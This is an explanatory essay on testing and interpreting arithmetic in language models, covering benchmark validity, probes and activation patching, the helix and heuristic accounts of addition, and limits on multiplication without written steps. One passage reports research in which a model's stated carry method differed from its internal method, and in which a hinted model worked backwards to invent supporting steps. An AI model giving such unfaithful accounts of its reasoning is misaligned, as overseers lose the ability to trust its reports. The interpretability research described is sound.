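A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and may then allow that person to drive for decades. This works fairly well because a person uses the same eyes, memory and judgement on every road. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, so a short test gives some information about abilities it didn't cover. But this can fail even for people. The market children of Kolkata and Delhi handled awkward sales easily but did badly at school division.

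People also tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, and examiners know them from long experience. A maths exam tests carrying and borrowing because that is where pupils go wrong. It has no questions written in alternating capitals, because a pupil who can read them will multiply the numbers just as well.

A correlation between skills in people doesn't show that the same skills are correlated in models, so that has to be measured separately. McCoy and colleagues point out that exams written for people can make a model look more like a person than it is. Most questions have only one right answer, so a model that gets it right gives the same answer as a person who does. If the model has weaknesses that people don't share, the exam is unlikely to reveal them.

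Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine's failure may come from the test conditions, and that fair comparisons put people and machines under similar constraints. An arithmetic test doesn't meet this standard if people can use pencil and paper but the model must answer in one forward pass.

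The distinction between competence and performance can become an excuse, because if every failure counts as mere performance, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Someone who blames the conditions should therefore say which condition caused the failure, remove it and test again. Spacing out the letters of "strawberry" and giving Phi-2 a computer for its sums are both tests of this kind. A model can also perform well without being competent, for example if it has seen the exam questions before.

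### Checking whether a test measures what it claims to

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they faced the problem of knowing what a test measures long before AI researchers did. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

One way to check whether a narrow test measures a general ability is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If long multiplication measures reasoning, models that are good at it should also be good at logic puzzles and at finding errors in proofs, and this correlation should be stronger than the one between multiplication and, say,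 recalling capital cities. If all the scores rose together equally, multiplication scores might only reflect which models were bigger or newer.

Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no fixed set of questions can measure general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd assortments of objects, and a door marked "everything else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought that researchers were treating popular tests of image recognition and language like this museum, as if a limited and rather arbitrary collection could represent all of vision or language.

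*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often test designers deal with these problems. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models, from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Designers defined what they were trying to measure in 78.2% of the papers, but 47.8% of those definitions were of something with no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The infrequent use of these statistics helps to explain how the argument over GSM-Symbolic could arise.

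These counts are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review left out tests that AI companies publish outside conferences. Still, nearly every paper had at least one weakness, and many of the weaknesses were basic.

In 27.0% of the benchmarks, the designers used at least some questions simply because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school contest that forbids calculators and uses numbers that are convenient to work with by hand. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with awkward numbers, a point Yang and colleagues made about maths tests in general. Convenient numbers may be an advantage in a test of mathematical ideas, because they keep arithmetic out of the result.

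### Narrow claims from narrow tests

Narrow tests are still useful. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school maths problems, even though models have probably seen some of its questions. They have doubts about using it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

A narrow result is often what a user needs. A company that wants a model to add up invoices should test it on invoices, with numbers as long as the real ones and the irrelevant remarks that real invoices contain. If the model subtracts last month's discount from this month's total, that error matters to the company whether or not it counts as a failure of reasoning.

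Repeated failure on one simple task can refute the claim that a model can do anything a schoolchild can, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at reasoning in general. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure: those that come from the design of language models and affect many tasks, limits in particular subjects, and results that change with small differences in the question. Only the first kind would justify a broad conclusion, and a single test can't show which kind a failure is.

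Someone who dismisses a wrong sum as a narrow failure also can't treat one famous proof as evidence of ability at everything. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is very strong evidence that an AI system can do advanced mathematics with a mathematician's help. It is much weaker evidence that the system can plan a delivery route or notice that a customer is upset.

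## What happens inside a network when it adds

A correct sum does not show how anyone got it. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point about people in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, always correctly. Their answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models. Besides giving a network more sums, researchers can record every value in its forward pass and change any of them.

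### Reading and altering activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. It computes them using attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and MLPs, which are blocks of artificial neurons that transform the information at a single token.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on each layer of Llama 3 8B in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The probes could reliably recover the answer to a sum from about halfway through the model's 32 layers onward, and only at the last token of the question.

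A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to research on carrying. Earlier work had detected carries in the activations without showing that they affected the answer, so the mechanisms that researchers have found for addition may be incidental to how models add.

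Altering the activations gives stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on 21 + 17 and saved its activations. They then ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with the saved version. If this makes the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component matters to the answer. Researchers can also switch a component off, or fix it at its average value, and see what the model can no longer do.

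### Rotations in a small network

The clearest results come from tiny networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, which is called addition modulo 113. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock.

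On a clock, 7 is a turn of 210° and 8 is a turn of 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn and another 90°, or three o'clock. The network also places numbers on circles, but it stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and adding two cosines does not add the angles. It has to combine them using the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

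For 210° and 240°, the first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is correct.

The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights. Each of the five cosines reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct remainder. On any one circle, though, the nearest wrong answer gets 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The near misses differ from circle to circle, so the total picks out the right answer clearly.

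Nanda and colleagues found that the network's performance fell to chance when they removed these five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others. This is strong evidence that the network relies on these five frequencies to add.

At first the network relied on memorised answers rather than this method. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of those right, while still failing on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. The rotations had been building up gradually before then, alongside the memorised answers. Its score on the training sums was perfect both when it relied on memory and when it used the method, so nobody could tell from that score which it was doing.

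Similar networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they do it by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. The network can multiply the two numbers by adding their exponents, which it can do on a circle.

These networks have a general procedure, but it works only for the numbers they can take as input. Other networks may use a different one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. Ordinary addition also needs carries, which a circle doesn't provide. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer network trained on ordinary addition handled each digit in a separate, parallel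 stream and did badly on one rare kind of sum.

### The number helix

A general language model is trained on much more than addition, so it might add quite differently from a network trained only to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

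All three turned out to place numbers on circles as well. They also place them along a line, so that larger numbers lie further along. Moving along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, like a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number by one line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the positions on the circles are:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position means |
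|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | ends in 95 |

The smaller circles can help distinguish numbers that are close together on the largest one. On the largest circle, 95 and 96 are less than four degrees apart, so a little noise could confuse them, but on the smallest circle they are on opposite sides. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for accuracy, much as people add with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

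"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activations for that number with ones calculated from the helix formula for the right number. This moved the model towards the right sum nearly as much as the right number's real activations did (7.21 against 8.34 on the paper's scale). A polynomial with as many terms scored 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect.

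The researchers also traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. The researchers suspect that the model builds this helix using the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate that step. The evidence is therefore good for how the model stores the numbers and their sum, but weaker for how it computes the sum.

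The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, although Llama was by far the best at adding. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or solving $x - a = 0$, a generic summary of the activations worked better than the helix. This suggests that models store more about numbers than the helix describes.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia, along with two Llama 3 models, but came to a different conclusion. They looked at individual neurons and found a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each cover some of the sums.

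In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, when it has a certain digit pattern, or when the two operands are equal. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the scores of a set of numbers that includes 158, so 158 ends up with the highest total even though no single neuron picks it out.

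The network needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of its later layers to get the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules that a person would recognise. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums to which it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell by less. The losses were limited because several unrelated rules support each answer.

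Slightly more rules covered the sums the model got wrong than the sums it got right, though the researchers had expected fewer. The model got those sums wrong because the rules didn't promote the right answer strongly enough.

I don't think these findings contradict the helix as much as the titles of the two papers suggest.

A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a partial rule, and it also detects a position on the circle that repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons that matter most in GPT-J follow the same periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues say such periodic features are only part of how models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe may be one of several that a model combines.

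Both teams used only numbers that the models read as a single token each, up to 99 in one study and about 1,000 in the other, so neither result shows what happens with longer numbers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently, because the column method depends on splitting a number into digits.

### The same rules in new settings

An arithmetic rule is of limited use if it works only when a problem is written as an equation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as bare sums, word problems and Python code. The models used a small set of neurons across all three formats, and each neuron tended to follow the same kind of rule regardless of format.

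Sometimes a model solved a calculation in one format and failed it in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected over 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that the neurons control the answer in both formats. It is weaker evidence that the model could have solved the failed version, because the copied activations came from an attempt that had already produced the right answer.

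*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds months by converting them to ordinary numbers and using the same base-10 machinery it uses for sums. To find the month six months after August, it could add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert that to February. The paper argues that this reuse is a good reason to trust the model on new sums, and that saying a model understands is a claim about this kind of internal organisation.

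### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the best-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features affected which others. They then altered features in the real model to test their findings.

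When the model adds 36 and 59 without written steps, it works along two paths at once. One path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits and what is in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

This method needs no separate carry. A rough estimate is enough if it is less than five away from the true sum, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, so when the method fails, the answer should typically have the right last digit but be off by ten.

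The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in places that did not look like sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. That year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. In another test, the model had to complete (4 + 5) * 3, and it used 9 as an intermediate result instead of giving it as the answer.

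The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced that conversation too, and found the same two paths as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's account differs from its method because it learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance.

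The explanation is therefore good evidence that the model has learned the carry method, but poor evidence that the model used it. The same caution applies when a model explains how it reached a diagnosis or a legal opinion. Steps written before the answer, unlike later explanations, can affect the result, but they can also mislead. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model was given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation and worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer.

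This is one sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

### What wrong answers reveal

Different methods should produce different mistakes. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers at a time. Because the model writes the leading digit first, it has to work out each carry in advance.

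In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and units add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations follow the continuous quantity 1.51, not just the whole number 1. They propose that the model estimates this quantity with some noise and then rounds down. A small error around 1.51 doesn't change the carry, but if the true value is 0.99, a small error can push the estimate over 1 and make the hundreds digit one too high. The model's mistakes did cluster near these whole-number thresholds.

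A probe could often read the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote a wrong one. Wen and colleagues used this to check the model's answers as it wrote them and corrected many mistakes. So a wrong digit does not always mean the model lacked the information it needed.

Much larger models make similar errors. Bie and colleagues found that most mistakes in long additions came from misjudging a borderline carry or misaligning the two numbers. These two errors accounted for 92.4% of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5.

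In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested whether the rounding account also explains multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B and found that it did not. The model's errors did not cluster near the thresholds, perhaps because a product combines so many smaller products and carries. Its wrong answers were still usually about the right size, differing from the correct answer by an average of only 1.1%.

When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time. A random wrong digit would match about 44% of the time, since four of the nine do. For 47 × 86 = 4042, the model would therefore be much more likely to answer 4022 or 4062 than 4052. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were instead off by one, as in addition.

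Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity (odd or even) more reliably than the exact digit. That would fit the helix, which has a separate circle for parity, but they studied only the model's answers, not its internal workings. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested. The Llama and Gemma models were also much less accurate, so they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to show.

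Language models do not seem to multiply by the schoolbook method either. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two models on two-digit multiplication, and both became better at partial products such as 47 × 6. But training the models on partial products beforehand made them worse at the full multiplication. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models do not use partial products to multiply. That may be too strong, because narrow training can damage other skills, and a small network trained differently did learn to use partial products for four-digit multiplication.

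Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, showed two Qwen models a multiplication problem and measured how likely each was to continue with a description of column multiplication, of splitting a number into parts, or of rounding and adjusting. Both favoured splitting, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36. People also switch between these strategies depending on the numbers. However, the test measures which description a model is likely to write, and Claude's account of 36 + 59 shows that a model's description can differ from the method it uses.

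### Is a collection of rules understanding?

One reading of these findings is that a collection of partial rules does not amount to understanding addition. Someone who understands addition knows why carrying works and can add numbers of any length. A neuron that makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely encodes neither the reason nor the general method, and hundreds more like it only extend the range of sums the network gets right.

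The other reading is that people add in much the same way. We recall that 6 + 9 is 15, notice that 36 + 59 must be a little under 100, and use a written procedure when the numbers get long. Few of us run the column method in our heads for every sum, yet we are still considered to understand addition. On this view, understanding depends on whether these skills work together reliably and whether the person has a general method to fall back on.

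The two readings predict different results for larger numbers. If a model has only rules fitted to the numbers it was trained on, its accuracy should collapse just beyond that range, whether or not it can write out its steps. If it adds like a person, it should fail at long sums without writing out its steps but succeed when it writes them, with occasional slips that become more likely as the sum gets longer.

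Some evidence supports the first prediction. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* reports that training can improve a model's internal representation of numbers while its accuracy still collapses on longer additions. But longer additions test both whether the model can represent an unfamiliar length and whether it can apply the procedure to it.

Mohsenvand's results with written steps support the second prediction, at least for the strongest models. Partial rules could still supply the single-digit sums and products that the column method needs, while the written steps supply the method. Nobody has yet traced this in the leading models, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports no known earlier work showing that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm internally.

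A model may also change its method as numbers grow. Raju and Netrapalli found that two models' errors in long additions rose in a regular way, while Gemini Pro's were erratic. When they made Gemini Pro follow one fixed procedure, its errors became regular too. They suspect it had been using different methods for different lengths.

Even a deliberately built procedure has limits in a network of fixed depth. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition algorithm directly into the weights of two small Qwen models. The agent could practise on numbers of up to 12 digits, and the final test used numbers of up to 30. All ten versions could lose a carry that had to pass through a run of columns whose digits add up to 9, with the run needed ranging from five to eight columns depending on the version. Like a pocket calculator with a limited display, each version therefore computes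 something like Kripke's strange rule, which agrees with addition until the sum becomes awkward enough.

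## Why long multiplication fails without written steps

Kreitner and colleagues asked GPT-5 to do 500 multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits, without using a calculator. It got 14.2% exactly right with its reasoning set to the minimum and 97.8% with long reasoning.

Some people think the low score without written steps exposes a lack of reasoning that the steps cover up, because a model that really understood multiplication wouldn't need thousands of words of working. Others point out that hardly anyone can multiply two fifteen-digit numbers in their head, and think the model, like a person without paper, only lacked room to work.

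### Accuracy by condition

Kreitner and colleagues made the same comparison for several other models, all from 2025. For five of them, the table gives the percentage of products each model got exactly right.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Long reasoning | Average tokens with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 | 97.8 | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2 | 64.2 | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2 | 63.6 | 6,921 |
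| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 | 42.2 | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 27.8 | 13,698 |

Long reasoning helped all five models, though not equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most but got little more than a quarter of the problems right, while GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 87.2% right with an average of only 1,820 tokens.

The models did more than guess when they answered directly. On average, GPT-5 got roughly the first four or five of a product's 15 digits right, and it got 76.6% of additions exactly right under the same conditions.

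Small models from 2026 also struggle to multiply directly. Bolton and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit by two-digit products right, but only 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit products and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit products. Among products of the same size, the models they tested generally did better when fewer columns produced a carry (40 × 22 has no carries, while 99 × 55 has three).

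Three leading models that wrote out their steps got every product right in Mohsenvand's tests of October 2026, which went up to twenty digits by twenty. When a model uses a tool, ordinary software computes the product, so the only mistakes left are in how the model uses the tool.

Asking a model to write steps does not guarantee good ones. Patil and colleagues told seven models from 2024 and 2025 to work step by step. The stronger models stayed above 50% accuracy on problems up to eight digits by eight, the weaker ones started failing at four digits, and all seven scored zero at fifteen. Any answer within half a percent counted as correct, so at fifteen digits the models were getting either the length of the product or its first few digits wrong. They may have lost track of how many digits there were.

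Patil and colleagues also gave the models long sums of single-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven models handled 12 products without a mistake, and all seven were failing by 30, although the largest had about 30 times as many weights as the smallest. Patil and colleagues concluded that the architecture cannot hold so many intermediate results. But multiplying two twenty-digit numbers involves 400 single-digit products, and Mohsenvand's three models could do it when they wrote out the steps. The limit probably came from how the earlier models wrote out their work, since a model that keeps a running total never has to hold 30 results at once.

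### Why the middle digits are the hardest

In the column method, each column adds its digit products to the carry from the right, keeps the last digit and passes on the rest. For 3274 × 5816, with the columns counted from the right starting at zero, this gives:

| Column | Products | Sum of products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×6 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
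| 1 | 4×1 + 7×6 | 46 | 2 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4×8 + 7×1 + 2×6 | 51 | 4 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4×5 + 7×8 + 2×1 + 3×6 | 96 | 5 | 101 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 7×5 + 2×8 + 3×1 | 54 | 10 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 2×5 + 3×8 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3×5 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The product of 3274 and 5816 is 19,041,584. Its last digit depends only on 4 × 6, but its thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products, which together involve all eight digits of the question. Changing 3274 to 3275 gives 19,047,400, and changing it to 4274 gives 24,857,584. Either change turns the thousands digit from 1 into 7.

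The leading digits depend on even more products, but most of these barely affect them. For example, changing 3274 to 3275 does not change the 19 at the start of the answer. As *Faith and Fate* pointed out, a network can therefore often get both ends of the answer right from a few digits of the numbers being multiplied, but there is no such shortcut for the middle digits.

### What a two-layer network can learn

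Bai and colleagues looked for where long multiplication becomes too hard for a network to learn. They trained small networks from scratch on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit products. The networks wrote the lowest digit first, as people do on paper, but could not write out intermediate steps. A two-layer network and a twelve-layer network both got less than 1% of the answers right.

Both networks got about 80% of the individual digits right. They quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, then the hundreds digit, but never the four in between. When Bai and colleagues changed single digits in the question, the middle digits of the answer did not respond to all the digits that should affect them.

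The two-layer network also got only about 1% right on the products it had trained on, even after 60 passes through them, so it had neither memorised the answers nor found a method. If it had only memorised them, it would have done well on those products and badly on new ones.

Bai and colleagues then trained another two-layer network on the same problems with the working written out as partial products and a running sum. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. This network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

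The network's method resembles the one used on paper. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at one of the earlier tokens. The second layer then retrieves the products needed for each answer digit. The network places the ten digits on two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, similar to the circles other researchers found in networks that add.

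In another version, they gave the network no written steps but added a second training objective. Besides predicting each digit, the network had to predict the column's total, such as the 101 in column 3 above. It got 99% of the products right.

All three versions had two layers, so lack of capacity can't explain why the first one failed. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to improve the predictions a little. A half-built method for the middle digits probably doesn't improve the predictions at all, so training doesn't move the network towards a complete one. Training with either the written working or the column totals rewards the network for a partial method.

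The first network lacked something we could call reasoning, because it had no method for finding the middle digits, and adding layers did not give it one. GPT-5 is different because it can carry out the method in writing.

But the experiment covers only one size of product, and the researchers had to know the method to supply the hints. It also doesn't show that training on answers alone must fail. Bai and colleagues mention a model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* describes work by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining more layers, reversed answers, a better balance of examples and practice on short numbers first.

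### Multiplication on a grid

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependency, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* argues that this distance comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them all at once. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves neighbouring digits.

The argument's working example uses binary numbers, whose digits are all 0 or 1. It starts from a grid that already contains the product of every digit of one number with every digit of the other. At each step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, where they are added and carried. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the column totals are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the lowest place. After carrying, this becomes 100011, which is 35.

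A network with only 321 adjustable weights learned the rule for a single step, which uses just a cell and its immediate neighbours. It trained for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six binary digits. Applied repeatedly, the rule gave the right answer in every test, with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits, 683 times the length of the longest in training.

This impressive result shows that the procedure is simple, but the setup made the task much easier for the network. The grid supplied all the digit products, so the network only had to add and carry. It was trained on the correct next state for each step, which is much like learning from written working. It could also take as many steps as it needed, about 4,100 for the longest numbers, while a language model that answers directly gets one pass through its layers for each token of the answer.

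The grid layout alone was not enough either. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, learned each step perfectly from the same grid but failed at repeating the steps on larger grids. The proposed explanation is that its attention divides a fixed total among all the cells, so weights that suit a small grid are wrong for a large one.

I don't think the two papers disagree about much that matters here. The thousands digit of 3274 × 5816 depends on all eight digits however we arrange them. On a grid, a network can collect that information a little at a time over many steps, while Bai and colleagues' networks had to collect it within two layers. The grid result supports the view that models lack room to work, because it shows that multiplication becomes easy for a tiny network that can take enough small steps.

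### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but each layer can do many operations at once. Whether a network can multiply in one pass therefore depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel.

Most steps in long multiplication can be done in parallel. For 3274 × 5816, the sixteen digit products don't depend on one another, so they can all be computed first. The column sums come next and are also independent. From right to left, they are 24, 46, 51, 96, 54, 34 and 15. If we write their units digits in one row and their tens digits in another, shifted one place to the left, we get 5,446,164 and 13,595,420, which add up to 19,041,584.

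Even the carries in that last addition can all be worked out at the same time, because each depends only on the column sums. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9.

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a similar trick works for numbers of any length. A fixed number of layers of simple counting units is enough, as long as the layers get wider as the numbers get longer. So the fixed depth of a forward pass does not by itself rule out multiplication. But a real model's width is also fixed, and the number of digit products grows with the square of the length, so any model's layers will be too narrow for long enough numbers.

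Other kinds of arithmetic are harder to do in parallel. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied long expressions with nested brackets, such as (3 + 4) × (2 + 6), using a number system in which no value gets large. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits, they proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression.

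They showed that a transformer of one fixed size can evaluate such expressions if it writes out the steps. For example, it writes 7 × (2 + 6), then 7 × 8, then 56. Each line requires one small operation and some copying, and a longer expression requires more lines. This is the clearest mathematical case for the view that models lack room, but it concerns long expressions, not a single product of two long numbers.

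Precision matters more for a single product. Networks often store their internal values with few digits to save memory. One common format, bfloat16, can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly, but only even numbers between 256 and 512. A column total in a four-digit product can be as high as 350, so a single value in this format can't always distinguish a total from the next whole number, and an error of one makes a digit of the answer wrong.

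Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that if precision stays fixed as numbers get longer, a transformer can still add two numbers, but to multiply them directly its size has to grow faster than any polynomial in their length. If the precision can rise slowly with length, a much smaller network is enough. These proofs describe how the required size grows, not the length at which a particular model will fail. A model can also spread a total over several values, as it seems to do with circles, so it isn't bound by the limit of a single value.

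### When the steps are too big

Written steps help only if each one is small enough for the network to do. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, taught six-layer networks to write out their working in all four operations. For 84 × 32, the working lists the partial products 2400, 160, 120 and 8, then their sum, 2688.

After long training, the networks got every test addition and subtraction right but only 2 of the 25 multiplications. They usually found the partial products correctly, including the zeros. They failed on the last line, where a three-digit by three-digit problem requires adding nine numbers at once. Bai and colleagues avoided this by using written steps that add each new partial product to a running sum.

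The form of the steps can matter a lot in division. Kasliwal's networks got 4% of divisions right when their written steps involved guessing large chunks of the answer. They reached 86.7% on division by a single digit when they used the school method, which finds one digit at a time. But Kasliwal also changed the order of training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the steps.

Adding nine numbers on one line is a smaller version of the original problem, because the network again has to do too much before it can write anything down. This may partly explain why models differ so much in what they gain from long reasoning, since writing thousands of tokens helps little if the model still has to do too much in one crucial line.

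### Digit order and number encoding

Writing the lowest digit first makes addition much easier to learn, but it helps less with multiplication. The networks that failed in Bai and colleagues' experiments already wrote their answers in reverse, but they still had to compute and add several products at once to get each middle digit.

How a number is encoded for the network also matters. Kreitner and colleagues compared five encodings in a small, six-layer language model that answered without written steps. They trained it on 30 million examples of each task, and it had to handle comparisons, arithmetic and ordinary text at the same time.

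| How the model receives a number | Additions exactly right | Multiplications exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 96.2% | 78.4% |
| Tokens of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% |
| One token, scaled by the number's size (xVal) | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| One token, positions on circles (FoNE) | 76.7% | 16.4% |
| One token, binary digits (BitTokens) | 97.7% | 97.8% |

A network that represents numbers as positions on circles can add them by adding angles, but no such shortcut exists for multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues argue that to multiply, the network must recover the digits, do the column sums and carries, and then convert the result back into positions on circles. Their argument may also help explain why language models, many of which appear to place numbers on circles, are much better at adding than at multiplying.

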